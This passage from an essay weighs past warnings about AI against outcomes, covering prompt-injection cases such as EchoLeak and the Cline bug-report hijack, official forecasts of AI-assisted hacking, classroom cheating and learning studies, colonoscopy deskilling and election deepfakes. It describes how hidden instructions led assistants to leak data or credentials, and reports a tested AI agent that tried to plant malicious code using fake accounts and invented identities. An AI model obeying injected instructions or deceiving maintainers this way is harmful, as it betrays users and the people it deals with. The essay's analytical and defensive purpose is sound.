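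They also said attackers might use the technique to steal data through assistants that read email, spread scams, hide instructions in code, distort search summaries, and build worms that copy themselves from one mailbox to the next.

### From demonstration to attack

Researchers soon demonstrated working attacks. In 2023 one used a shared document to make Google's chatbot Bard send a user's earlier conversations to an outsider, and Google fixed the flaw. A more serious flaw, EchoLeak, became public in June 2025. The company Aim Security had found it in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant built into office software that many large companies use. An attacker could send an employee an email with hidden instructions. When the employee later asked Copilot an ordinary question, it could retrieve the email and leak confidential material without the employee clicking on anything. Microsoft rated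 the flaw critical, fixed it and said it had affected no customers.

EchoLeak closely resembles Willison's story about Marvin and the email attack that Greshake and colleagues described. Nobody is known to have been harmed by it, so it was a near miss rather than an incident. An attack on Cline, a popular coding tool, did reach users. Cline's developers used an AI agent to sort bug reports from the public. The researcher Adnan Khan discovered that an attacker could take over the agent by putting instructions in the title of a bug report and, with the help of a second weakness, obtain the credentials for publishing new versions of Cline. Khan warned the developers privately, but they were slow to act, and an anonymous attacker published a doctored version. Willison, who described the case in March 2026, notes that this version installed another AI agent on users' computers but did nothing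 worse.

The table gives the lead times in months, from each warning to the month when each case became public or Willison described it.

| Warning | To EchoLeak (June 2025) | To the Cline attack (March 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Preamble's private report (May 2022) | 37 | 46 |
| Willison names the problem (September 2022) | 33 | 42 |
| Greshake and colleagues (February 2023) | 28 | 37 |

Greshake and colleagues' warning came less than a year before the first serious case if the Bard demonstration counts as one, but if only a large theft counts, the first case has not happened yet.

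The warnings came without a fix, although two or three years is long enough to redesign almost any software. Willison told RedMonk that he could not tell developers how to fix prompt injection, although he can do so when he finds an ordinary security hole. Filters that stop most attacks are not enough, because attackers keep trying until one gets through.

The more dependable measures limit what an AI system can do after an attacker has taken it over. Willison calls the ability to access private data, read text from strangers and send information out a "lethal trifecta" when one system has all three. Removing any one of them prevents an attacker from stealing the data. In June 2026, 49 months after Preamble's report, OpenAI began offering ChatGPT users an optional Lockdown Mode, which restricts ChatGPT's ability to send information out.

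Other items on the 2023 list have since appeared. In July 2026 Håkon Måløy demonstrated a worm that spreads through Microsoft Word. Hidden instructions in one document make Copilot copy them into the next, and Microsoft had not found a complete remedy after 144 days. The same month, Mascellino (2026) reported in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* that the security company Zscaler had found websites with hidden text meant to steer AI agents into making cryptocurrency payments. By August, criminals were developing tools for such attacks, according to Underhill's *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026). These cases share the mechanism that Greshake and colleagues described, so the matches are probably not just luck from a long list of predictions.

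### The attack that Willison keeps predicting

In 2023 Willison thought that people would not take prompt injection seriously until an attack made headlines. He has expected one ever since. In *LLM predictions for 2026, shared with Oxide and Friends* (2026), he admitted that he predicts every six months that it is coming soon, "and every six months it doesn't happen." He then repeated the prediction, this time expecting a "Challenger disaster" in 2026 involving coding agents, which are AI systems that write and run programs on a person's computer.

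In May 2026 Willison wrote that the disaster had still not happened. In August he repeated the prediction and added that he would dearly like to be wrong. Several events have come close in some respect. The Cline attack was a real prompt injection against a coding agent, but a mild one. Around the end of May, hackers took over prominent Instagram accounts by asking Meta's AI support chatbot to link them to new email addresses. The takeovers made headlines, but the hackers did not have to insert any hidden instructions because Meta had given the chatbot too much power, and Willison thinks the incident hardly counts.

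The latest candidate for the disaster Willison had in mind is a prompt injection scandal at a very large company, though it is not on the scale he meant. The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026) reported in December that the Chinese company had been sending AI agents prompts that asked for local data and the agents' operating instructions. Alibaba Cloud called this an anti-abuse measure and said it would stop.

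As of early December 2026, no known attack clearly fits Willison's prediction. It has arguably come true if any prompt injection that makes the news counts, but not if the attack must involve a coding agent and cause grave damage. Willison never said how large the damage had to be. His earlier versions of the prediction were false alarms, at least about timing.

He draws on an essay by the security researcher Johann Rehberger, *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, to explain why the quiet years should not reassure anyone. Rehberger borrowed the phrase "normalization of deviance" from the sociologist Diane Vaughan, who studied the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. Engineers had seen hot gas damage the seals in the shuttle's booster rockets on earlier flights, but each safe return made the damage seem more acceptable to NASA. The shuttles had flown 24 missions without losing a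 crew before a seal failed on a cold morning and seven people died.

Rehberger argues that companies are treating AI in the same way. They let an agent act without supervision, nothing bad happens, and they supervise it less the next time. In his words, they "confuse the absence of a successful attack with the presence of robust security." Willison includes himself among the people who do this.

About six half-years passed between September 2022 and January 2026 without a headline-grabbing attack. If such an attack had a 50% chance of happening in each half-year, the chance of seeing none in all six would have been 0.5⁶, or less than 2%. At 20%, it would have been 0.8⁶, or 26%. The lack of an attack is therefore good evidence that Willison was too pessimistic about timing, but it is compatible with a one-in-five risk every six months. The risk has probably not stayed constant, as people have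 given agents more and more access.

This defence can excuse any warning that fails. A person who has predicted an earthquake every year for thirty years can also say that people have grown complacent. Willison's position is better because researchers can check whether the weakness is still there.

When Fernando Irarrázaval invited the public to extract a secret from his AI assistant by email, about 2,000 people made 6,000 attempts, and all of them failed. Anthropic commissioned a test of the automatic safeguards in its coding agent, Claude Code, and none of 720 attempts succeeded against its newest models. If future attacks were a random sample of attempts like those made against Irarrázaval's assistant, 6,000 failures would suggest a success rate below about one in 2,000, but a determined attacker doesn't pick attempts at random.

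Later in August, Rehberger got malicious code past the same safeguards with a method that he says works 80% of the time. The method relied on a booby-trapped file rather than hidden instructions, so it is not prompt injection in the strict sense. Constantin (2026) reported in *AI agent security* that four research teams had broken AI agents in four different ways within ten days in July. The best-defended systems seem to have become much harder to attack by prompt injection. Willison accepts this, but he still would not use one where a single successful attack could do irreversible damage.

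### Official forecasts of AI-assisted attacks

Criminals can also use AI to attack ordinary computers. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, has published forecasts about this. They are easier to check than most forecasts because British intelligence analysts use probability words with agreed numerical ranges. "Almost certain" means 95% or more, "highly likely" means roughly 80 to 90%, and "unlikely" means roughly 25 to 35%.

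The first forecast, NCSC's *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat*, came out in January 2024 and covered the next two years. The second, NCSC's *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, followed in May 2025. These are four of their main judgements:

| Date | Judgement | Probability | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | AI will increase the volume and impact of attacks within two years | Almost certain | Serious attacks rose, but AI's share is unknown |
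| May 2025 | AI will increase attacks by improving existing techniques, not by creating new ones | Highly likely | Correct so far |
| May 2025 | Skilled criminals will turn AI models and security-testing tools into attack tools for others | Highly likely | Largely correct |
| May 2025 | Someone will develop fully automated, advanced attacks by 2027 | Unlikely | Open, but looking less unlikely |

The January 2024 judgement is the most confident and the hardest to assess. The NCSC dealt with 204 "nationally significant" attacks in the year to August 2025, up 129% from 89 the year before, according to Security on Screen's *UK experiencing four 'nationally significant' cyber attacks every week*. That rise falls within the forecast's two years, but the figures don't separate attacks that used AI from those that did not. The NCSC also didn't specify the size of the increase, so even a tiny one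 would have made the forecast correct, and an agency can get an excellent Brier score by giving a 95% probability to events that are almost certain to happen.

The NCSC was less accurate about how AI would help attackers. In January 2024 it expected AI to help mainly with social engineering (tricking people, for instance with well-written phishing emails). It thought AI would give only limited help with finding and exploiting software flaws, and mostly to attackers who were already skilled. By May 2025 it expected the most important development to be in finding and exploiting such flaws.

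The second view fits what the NCSC reported on 24 November 2026. Martin (2026) writes in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* that the NCSC had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Attackers were combining software written for testing a company's defences with cheap open models or illegally resold access to better ones. These tools search exhaustively and can find a forgotten key in minutes. But the attackers exploited no new weaknesses, and the NCSC said that good security practice would have prevented nearly everything it had seen.

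This matches the second and third judgements in the table well, including the use of testing tools. The NCSC is judging its own forecast here, but private security companies have also been tracking a rise, as Johnson (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*. The rise began eight months after the first forecast's two-year period ended.

It is unclear how many of these attacks are additional. Martin (2026) reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that software makers were issuing patches at record rates in September, but nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. In *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, Martin (2026) reported that the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, had warned on 3 November of an "unprecedented rise" in cyberattacks in the coming months,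 and that experts had still not seen exploitation increase. Three weeks later the NCSC dated the marked rise to September.

The agency may simply have learned of more cases in those three weeks. AI-assisted attacks can also increase while the total number of attacks stays the same, if criminals who would have attacked anyway switch to using AI, much as delusions about AI may replace older delusions. Some evidence suggests that the total is now rising. Kobie (2026) reported in *Security companies are turning away would-be clients* that by 1 December some companies were refusing new clients because they could not keep up. Those companies blamed AI, though others disagreed. Companies that refuse paying clients are probably not exaggerating how busy they are, but they may be wrong about the reason.

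The judgement about fully automated attacks may prove the least accurate. The NCSC wrote in May 2025 that skilled people would need to "remain in the loop". In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute was testing AI agents with their safeguards off and internet access when one of them, running Anthropic's Mythos 5, tried to insert malicious code into a real public software project. It created one account to submit the code and another to vouch for it, and it emailed the project's maintainers under invented names. The attempt failed, according to Willison's summary of the institute's report. No person was steering the attack, but it does not refute the forecast, because no criminal was involved and this kind of trickery may not count as "advanced". If someone does carry out an advanced, fully automated attack before the forecast period ends, a forecast of 30% will score 0.49, which is poor.

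The shortest-range warning was the most accurate about timing. In June 2026 the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of Britain, the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, said that AI would transform cyber attack and defence and that "the timeline is not years, it is months". The rise began about three months later. When the agencies issued the warning, the newest models were already finding flaws in large numbers. The agencies therefore had far more evidence than the NCSC did in January 2024, but their warning gave defenders far less time to prepare.

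The NCSC has since extended its projections to 2028 in *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion*. Some of its new statements are as hard to get wrong as the old ones, such as the judgement in *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) that AI is "highly likely" to increase attackers' speed, scale and efficiency. Others are much easier to check, including the agency's judgement that AI-powered malware is highly likely to feature in a ransomware attack on Britain's critical infrastructure by 2028.

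### What researchers expected in 2018

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018) contains an older set of warnings. Its 26 authors, who included specialists in security, AI and policy, considered only technologies that already existed or seemed plausible within five years. That period ended in February 2023, though they did not claim that every harm would have happened by then. Besides fraud with synthetic voices, they expected three developments in computer security that can now be checked.

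"The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence", a February 2018 report that looked five years ahead, predicted that AI would make it easy to write deceptive emails tailored to each victim, so criminals would no longer have to choose between reaching many people and being convincing. The prediction was right about the mechanism but slightly early. ChatGPT appeared three months before the five years ended, and by January 2024 the NCSC reported that criminals were already using AI for phishing. How much harm this did is less certain. Preamble cites a 1,265% rise in phishing emails between late 2022 and the third quarter of 2023, but that figure doesn't show how many of the emails were written by AI.

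They also expected AI to automate hacking. Such attacks began to rise markedly in Britain in September 2026, about three and a half years after the end of the period their forecast covered.

The third prediction in *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) was that attackers would exploit weaknesses in AI systems. Its examples were adversarial examples, which are inputs with small changes that make a system misclassify them, and data poisoning, which is the corruption of the material a system learns from. Neither is prompt injection, which had few possible targets in early 2018 because no widely used language models followed written instructions. A company that prepared only for the attacks named in the report would have checked its training data and image recognition, but might still have used an assistant that followed instructions in emails from strangers.

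Across these cases, security researchers were better at identifying the type of weakness than at predicting when attackers would exploit it or how much harm would follow. Willison expected a major attack too early, and Brundage and colleagues made the same mistake about automated hacking. The NCSC may have expected fully automated attacks too late.

A likely reason is that the type of weakness follows from how a system works, which researchers can examine. Once they knew that a model reads instructions and data as one text, they could work out that it might follow instructions in an email. The timing of attacks depends on things they can't examine, such as how much access companies will give their AI systems and whether criminals have an easier method, which they often do. An attacker who finds a working password, for example, doesn't need prompt injection. In the summer of 2026, AI models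 from several companies got into real computer systems during security tests, and Martin notes that most used basic means such as exposed credentials.

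## Teachers' and doctors' warnings about cheating and lost skill

Within weeks of ChatGPT's release in November 2022, teachers were predicting that far more students would cheat and that students would learn less. Unlike security researchers, who could examine the systems they were worried about, teachers had to guess what millions of teenagers would do with a new tool.

Cheating and lost skill can occur separately, though people often treat them as a single worry. A student who has her teacher's permission to ask a chatbot to explain every step of her homework isn't cheating, but she may learn very little. If another student used to copy his older sister's essays and now hands in a chatbot's, he is cheating as much as before.

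In December 2022 Daniel Herman, a high school teacher in California, published an essay in The Atlantic titled "The End of High-School English". The same month New York City's school system, the largest in the United States, blocked ChatGPT on its networks and devices at schools' request, according to Government Technology. Los Angeles and other large districts blocked it too. Education Week (2023) gave cheating as New York's reason, but the city's official warning was mostly about learning. Jenna Lyle, a spokeswoman for the school system, told Chalkbeat that the reasons were "negative impacts on student learning" and doubts about the safety and accuracy of what ChatGPT wrote. She also told Gizmodo that ChatGPT "does not build critical-thinking and problem-solving skills".

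David Banks, chancellor of New York City's public schools, announced a change of policy in a May 2023 essay, *ChatGPT caught NYC schools off guard*. He wrote that "knee-jerk fear" had overlooked what AI could do for students and teachers, though he also called the early caution justified. The main studies of the warnings about cheating and lost skill came out later, so his change of mind isn't evidence against either warning.

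### Did cheating surge?

Unlike most other researchers, Victor Lee, Denise Pope and colleagues at Stanford had run anonymous surveys of students about cheating before ChatGPT existed. They repeated the surveys at the same three high schools afterwards, and in *Cheating in the age of generative AI* (2024) they report that cheating stayed relatively stable. Lee and Pope had already told Spector (2023), in the interview *What do AI chatbots really mean for students and cheating?*, that it was about the same or had even fallen slightly.

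Cheating was also very common before ChatGPT. Geo News' *School cheating rates rising because of ChatGPT?* (2023) reports that 60 to 70% of students cheat, based on Stanford surveys at 40 American high schools. Piedmont Exedra's *High school cheating increase from ChatGPT?* (2024) cites surveys of more than 70,000 high school students from 2002 to 2015, which found that about 64% had cheated on a test.

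Anyone who expected the share of students who cheat to jump in ChatGPT's first year was therefore wrong. The warning may still prove right in the longer run, because few students were using the technology then. The Pew Research Center found that only 13% of American teenagers used ChatGPT for school in 2023. In its February 2026 survey, 54% were using chatbots for help with homework, according to *60% of American Teens Say AI Cheating Is Now 'Normal'* (Small, 2026). The two questions differ a little, but exposure has clearly grown a great deal since Lee and colleagues' study.

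Counting students who cheat, instead of acts of cheating, can also hide an increase in cheating. Suppose 65 of a school's 100 students each cheat twice a year, for a total of 130 acts. If chatbots arrive and the same 65 students each cheat once a week for the 40 weeks of the school year, the total rises twentyfold to 2,600 acts, but the share of students who cheat is still 65%.

Pew's 2026 survey seems much more alarming. Nearly six in ten of the 1,458 teenagers said students at their school used chatbots to cheat "very often" or "somewhat often", and one in ten relied on chatbots for most or all of their own schoolwork. But the cheating question was about other students. If thirty students in a school of a thousand cheat constantly and everybody knows it, all thousand can truthfully say it happens often. The answers also can't show how many of the cheaters would have copied from a friend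 in 2019. Surveying Lee and Pope's three schools again with the same questions would be more informative than another poll about classmates.

Schools can also measure cheating by running essays through software that estimates whether a machine wrote them, or by counting the students they discipline. These measures can disagree with surveys and with each other, even if everyone involved is careful and honest.

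If students lie in surveys about as much every year, the trend will still be roughly right. A change in what they count as cheating distorts the trend more. Pope told Stanford Graduate School of Education that students in her focus groups wonder why they can't use ChatGPT for the kind of help that a parent or tutor would give. A student who sees a chatbot's outline as ordinary help will sincerely say that she didn't cheat. Her school may not have a clear view either. UChicago Computer Science describes research that found rule-makers inviting students in one document to use generative AI for feedback, while also blocking every major platform.

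Detectors have a different weakness, which is that the number of essays they flag can fall even when cheating doesn't. Suppose chatbots wrote 100 of 1,000 essays, and a detector catches 80% of those and wrongly flags 2% of the honest ones. It will flag 98 essays, 80 by chatbots and 18 honest. If just as many students cheat the next year but reword their essays so that the detector catches only 30%, it will flag 48, and the headteacher may announce that cheating has halved.

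The number of disciplinary cases depends on how hard teachers look for cheating and whether they can prove it. If a school buys a detector, its cases will probably jump within a month. If parents then contest the evidence and teachers stop reporting, cases will fall regardless of how much students cheat.

Educators correctly predicted that students would hand in work written by chatbots. Nobody has shown that this made cheating as a whole more common, but the surveys are too coarse to rule out a substantial increase.

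### A thousand students and a maths test

The warning about learning is easier to test, because a researcher can give students a chatbot, take it away, and see what they can do. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues did this at a large Turkish high school in the autumn of 2023. According to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, nearly 1,000 students in about fifty classes, from the ninth to the eleventh grade, practised maths problems in four 90-minute sessions. Afterwards they took a test on the same material with no help.

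The researchers compared three groups. One practised without AI. Another could use GPT-4 through an ordinary chat window, much like ChatGPT. The last group used a version of the chatbot that the researchers had instructed to give hints and not to give away the answer. KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests* gives the results, all relative to the students without AI:

| Help during practice | Practice problems solved correctly | Score on the later test |
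|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chatbot | 48% more | 17% lower |
| Chatbot that gives hints | 127% more | No difference |

A 17% loss would turn a mark of 60 into about 50. In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) think that students used the ordinary chatbot as a "crutch", getting it to solve the problems and so missing the practice. The students overestimated how much they had learned, according to Knowledge at Wharton, so asking students is a poor way to find out whether a chatbot helps them learn.

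This experiment is good evidence for the warning, and better than any on cheating, because it compared similar students over the same weeks. It also came only about eighteen months after Lyle's statement. But it covered one school and one subject, and the students took the test soon after practising, so nobody knows how large the gap would have been a year later. GPT-4 also made mistakes, and some of the loss may have come from students learning wrong methods. The harm was also different from the one doctors worry about, because the students failed to gain a skill rather than losing one they already had.

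Lyle's statement was about ChatGPT in general, but the harm seems to depend heavily on whether the chatbot hands over the answer. The safeguards in the hint-giving chatbot removed nearly all the loss on the test. Students did far better in practice with it but showed no gain on the test, so a school that judged the chatbot by homework would have greatly overestimated its benefits.

Other experiments have found gains. *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* (2024) tested ChatGPT's worked solutions to maths problems on 274 people. Those who received ChatGPT's help improved by 17%, compared with 1.85% for those who received none. Help written by human tutors did slightly worse, but the difference could easily have been chance. ChatGPT had written the explanations in advance, so participants had no chatbot to do the rest of the work for them.

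*Unlocking potential in underachieving learners*, a March 2026 study, offers similar evidence. The AI in the study was not allowed to give answers and instead asked disadvantaged students about their strategies. The study concludes that AI designed this way can help students manage their own studying, which is encouraging, though that is not the same as doing better in exams.

Models have improved enormously since 2023, so the Turkish result may be out of date. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, a 2026 analysis that pools many studies of university students, found no significant difference in learning between studies that used ChatGPT-3.5 and studies that used ChatGPT-4. The analysis suggests that the tasks rarely needed the stronger model. This is some reason to think that a better model alone won't change the result, but both models are now old. A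 model that never makes a mistake in school maths may be a better tutor, but students may also be more tempted to use it to avoid doing the maths themselves.

### The ironies of automation

The idea that people lose skills they hand over to machines is much older than chatbots. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge published "Ironies of Automation", a short paper mainly about people who supervise automated industrial plants. Designers automate a process because they think machines are more reliable than people, but they leave a person in charge to take over when the machine can't handle a problem. Manual skills fade without use, so after some years of watching a screen, an experienced operator may have become an inexperienced one. The operator then has to take over when something unusual has gone wrong, which is when the job needs the most skill. People are also bad at watching a screen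 where almost nothing happens, because they can't concentrate on it for long.

Thirty-four years later, Cabitza, a computer scientist, and Rasoini and Gensini, both doctors, made a similar argument about medicine in the journal *JAMA* (2017). They warned that doctors who relied too much on machine learning could lose skills, an effect researchers call deskilling. In the long run, they wrote, this might cause "serious disruptions of performance or inefficiencies" whenever the technology failed (quoted in Becker's Hospital Review, *4 unintended effects of AI deployment in healthcare*).

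Within two months, McDonald, Ramagopalan and colleagues (2017) replied in *Unintended consequences of machine learning in medicine?* that such concerns might be fair but were not specific to machine learning. They were right, but that hardly counts against the warning, because if the same thing had already happened with other kinds of automation, there was more reason to expect it with machine learning.

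A better objection was that there was little evidence of lost skill. AHRQ PSNet, a patient safety site run by a US government agency, noted "limited evidence of deskilling" in reviews of earlier decision-support systems. Researchers had clearer evidence of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice even when it is wrong. Unlike deskilling, automation bias can affect doctors who are as skilled as ever and would do well without the machine.

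### Colonoscopies in Poland

In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera on a flexible tube to search the bowel for growths called adenomas, which can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one. Patients whose doctors have higher rates are less likely to get bowel cancer later. AI can help by marking suspicious spots on the screen as the camera moves. In 2019 the European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy advised caution about doctors losing skill by using such tools.

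In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) looked for lost skill among 19 doctors at four Polish clinics. The doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had 27.6 years of experience on average. The clinics had introduced AI at the end of 2021 in a trial that switched it on for some days and off for others, so the same doctors regularly worked without it. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before it arrived and the three months after.

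Doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of the earlier examinations and 22.4% of the later ones. If the drop was real and AI caused it, about 39 of the 648 patients in the second period had an adenoma that their doctor missed but would have found a few months earlier.

The study appeared eight years after the 2017 warning, but its before-and-after comparison is only as reliable as the assumption that nothing else changed. On 1 January 2022 Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme, which freed the clinics to take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggests in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths* that doctors may simply have been more tired or more rushed. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence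 in Colonoscopy*, adds that the study did not record how long the doctors spent looking as they withdrew the camera, which could make a large difference. The patients differed too, and although Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex, Zhou doubts that this accounted for all the differences.

Results from the days when the AI was on make the workload explanation more plausible. On those days the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, compared with 28.4% before the AI was introduced. Randomised trials had found that AI raises the rate by about eight percentage points on average, which would have meant a rate of about 36%. The gap between 25.3% and 28.4% could be chance, but something seems to have lowered the rate throughout the second period, both with and without AI, and a busier clinic would do that. Budzyń and colleagues instead suggest that AI has looked good in trials partly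 because it makes doctors worse on the days without it, which lowers the rate it is compared against.

In Bainbridge's account, operators lose skill because they stop practising, but the Polish doctors still did 648 examinations without AI in the second period, only about a fifth fewer than before. It is hard to see how someone with 27 years of experience could forget how to spot an adenoma under those conditions. If AI was to blame, it probably changed how carefully the doctors looked. Budzyń and colleagues suspect something similar, and they cite an experiment in which people's eyes moved around less during colonoscopies with AI.

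The doctors found about as many advanced adenomas per examination as before, and slightly more cancers (eight versus six). So the study doesn't show that any patient was seriously harmed, but the numbers are too small to rule it out.

### Later studies in Norway and Japan

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) is the closest thing to a replication of the Polish study, which Mori also worked on. Thirteen Norwegian doctors performed about 5,000 examinations in all, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted examinations that found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

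| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it. Once it was gone, neither group was significantly better or worse than at the start. The inexperienced doctors' small increase in the last column disappeared when the researchers adjusted for which doctor did each examination. The three who had found polyps least often at the start did few examinations in the last phase, which raised the group's average.

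This counts against lasting deskilling, though less than it seems to. The Norwegian doctors had stopped using AI altogether, while the Polish doctors still used it on other days. As Pedersen and colleagues point out, a temporary habit of looking less carefully could therefore have shown up in Poland and worn off in Norway. The Norwegian count also left out polyps under 5 mm. In Poland the rate of advanced adenomas didn't fall, so the doctors there may mostly have been missing small growths, which the Norwegian study would not have picked up. The result for the experienced doctors is also imprecise, as a fall in their rate to about 23% is within the study's margin of error.

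Okumura and colleagues, in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025), followed a Japanese centre for three years after it put AI in half of its examination rooms. Adenoma detection in the other rooms did not decline. However, doctors could have improved for other reasons over three years, which could hide a loss of skill.

Henry and East (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, suggest from the Japanese data that AI may also distract doctors with trivial growths. Doctors found 31 invasive cancers in the rooms without AI and only 16 in the rooms with it, although the two groups of patients were the same size and well matched. Okumura and colleagues answer in *Reply to Henry and East* that the cancers averaged about 2 cm across, too large for a doctor to overlook because of a few boxes on a screen, so the patients in the two groups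 probably differed in some unmeasured way. That explanation seems likelier, but the gap is still worrying, and only a randomised trial could settle the question.

Replying to several letters, Budzyń and colleagues said they meant to generate a hypothesis, not to prove one. In one of those letters, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that doctors may be shifting their attention to other parts of the job, such as making sure the camera sees the whole bowel. They consider this dangerous only if hospitals let the unaided skill disappear, and they recommend regular periods of work with the AI switched off. Bainbridge had similarly proposed that plant operators take manual control for a short time in every shift.

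It is still unclear whether the 2017 warning about doctors was right. The Polish study found a large fall, but the fall has other plausible causes, so the study does not confirm the warning, though people often cite it as if it did. Two other studies found no fall. They don't show that the warning was false, because it was about the long term and most doctors have used such tools for only a few years.

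### Why the warning about learning held up better

Teachers who said that students would learn less were relying on the fact that people learn to solve problems by solving them, which was true before computers existed. They could predict this without knowing how ChatGPT worked or how teenagers would feel about it, because they only needed to see that it would do the exercise for the student.

To predict a surge in cheating, teachers had to know what had been stopping students from cheating. About two-thirds of students were already cheating, so effort and the risk of getting caught can't have been stopping most of them. Chatbots reduce both, so the prediction would make sense if these had been the main obstacles. Pope says students usually cheat for reasons that have little to do with technology. Teachers see only the cheating they catch, so they may have misjudged how common it already was.

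This comparison is a little unfair to the people who warned about cheating. Researchers can measure learning with a maths test, but they have to rely on students to report their own cheating. If someone had measured cheating as well as Bastani and colleagues measured learning, the warning about cheating might look more accurate, especially after 2023. The warning about learning was also easier to satisfy, because it predicted "negative impacts on student learning" without giving a size or a date, so any loss in any school would have confirmed it.

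Decades of research on automation gave good reason to expect that unused skills would fade, but hospitals couldn't use it to predict whether three months of part-time AI use would affect a very experienced doctor. Studies since then still disagree.

The two warnings about students also called for different responses. A school worried about cheating might block chatbots or buy a detector. New York's block covered only the schools' own networks and devices, so it didn't stop students from using a chatbot for homework on a phone at home. It also would have blocked chatbots that give hints along with those that give answers. A school worried about lost learning would have had more reason to ask which kind its students were using, and to test the students without chatbots.

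## Warnings about election deepfakes and radiologists' jobs

Few people have carefully measured cheating since ChatGPT appeared, but many researchers and journalists looked for AI fakes in elections and found much less damage than experts had feared. A deepfake is a realistic AI-made image, video or recording of something that never happened. Deepfakes have hurt many people, but mostly through sexual images and fraud. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's 2016 prediction about radiologists' jobs failed more plainly. It differs from the other warnings because he is an expert on AI, not radiology.

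### A fake on the eve of a vote

In *Deep Fakes*, the American law professors Chesney and Citron (2018) gave an early and detailed warning about elections. They worried most about timing. Voters cannot take back their decision after election day, so a fake recording of a candidate could sway them if it came out too late to be debunked. Chesney and Citron wrote that fakes timed well enough were "bound to tip an outcome sooner or later". They described the mechanism precisely but set no deadline, so no election result could contradict their prediction.

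In January 2024, the World Economic Forum (2024) ranked misinformation and disinformation as the most severe short-term global risk, and attributed the concern largely to AI. Almost three billion people were due to vote over the next two years. The ranking came from a survey in which 1,490 experts from academia, business, government and civil society rated the severity of many risks over one, two and ten years (IISD, *Misinformation, polarization among top short-term risks*).

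Most of these experts were presumably not election specialists, and the category they ranked first includes lies that politicians tell without AI. The two years ended in January 2026, but the ranking can't be scored because the experts gave no probabilities.

### What researchers found in 2024

In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) examined every use of AI in that year's elections that the magazine WIRED had collected. They judged whether each one was meant to deceive voters, and estimated what similar material would have cost without AI.

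Kapoor and Narayanan found no intent to deceive in 39 of the 78 cases. For example, one Californian candidate who had lost his voice to laryngitis openly used an AI clone of it to read out messages he typed. Of the other 39 cases, four were financial scams and 35 were attempts at political deception. Kapoor and Narayanan estimated that producing each deceptive item without AI would have cost no more than a few hundred dollars. The best known was a phone call in which a fake Joe Biden told people in New Hampshire not to vote in the primary, which a human impersonator could have recorded.

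The News Literacy Project found that misinformation about the US election involved "cheap fakes" seven times as often as AI. A cheap fake is a clip that someone has slowed down or cut with ordinary tools, or taken out of context.

Kapoor and Narayanan classified the cases themselves, after having predicted that AI would not cause a misinformation apocalypse. WIRED's list was also incomplete, since the German Marshall Fund collected 133 deepfakes over a slightly longer period. Kapoor and Narayanan's cost estimates show only that deceivers didn't need AI, and deception that costs little can still do harm.

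The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, came to a similar conclusion by monitoring campaigns as they happened. Its researchers confirmed just 16 viral cases of AI disinformation or deepfakes during the British general election of July 2024, according to IET's *Researchers find no evidence that AI-generated content impacted recent European elections* (2024). Europarabct reports that they found 11 in the French and European Parliament elections combined. An earlier institute report found AI interference in 19 of 112 national elections since January 2023, according to TechInformed. Gilbert + Tobin's *How much did AI disrupt the year of elections* quotes a passage that describes "far higher – albeit still relatively moderate – volumes" in the American campaign.

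Stockwell, in *Written evidence from The Alan Turing Institute*, told the British parliament that there was no conclusive evidence that AI fakes had meaningfully affected any election result in 2024. His reasons were that AI fakes were few compared with false statements by politicians and influencers, and that the people who watched the fakes mostly agreed with the message already.

This is good evidence against a large effect, but it could easily miss a small one that changed the result. Suppose a candidate wins by 5,000 votes out of a million. A fake that made just over 2,500 people switch sides, about 0.25% of voters, would have decided the election. A poll of 1,000 people has a margin of error of about three percentage points, so it could not detect a shift that small.

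Slovakia's election in September 2023 came closest to what Chesney and Citron had warned about. Two days before the vote, during a legally required pause in campaigning, a fake recording spread in which the liberal leader Michal Šimečka seemed to discuss rigging the election. The method and timing matched the warning almost exactly. Šimečka's party lost by about five percentage points, but that is a lot to attribute to one recording, and nobody has shown that it decided the election.

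Preparation may have prevented some of the harm from election deepfakes, as it may have with nuclear power. Arizona officials rehearsed their response to deepfakes in December 2023, according to the Brennan Center. But most of the 2024 fakes that researchers studied reached the public and still seem to have changed few minds.

### The forecast that the fears were overblown

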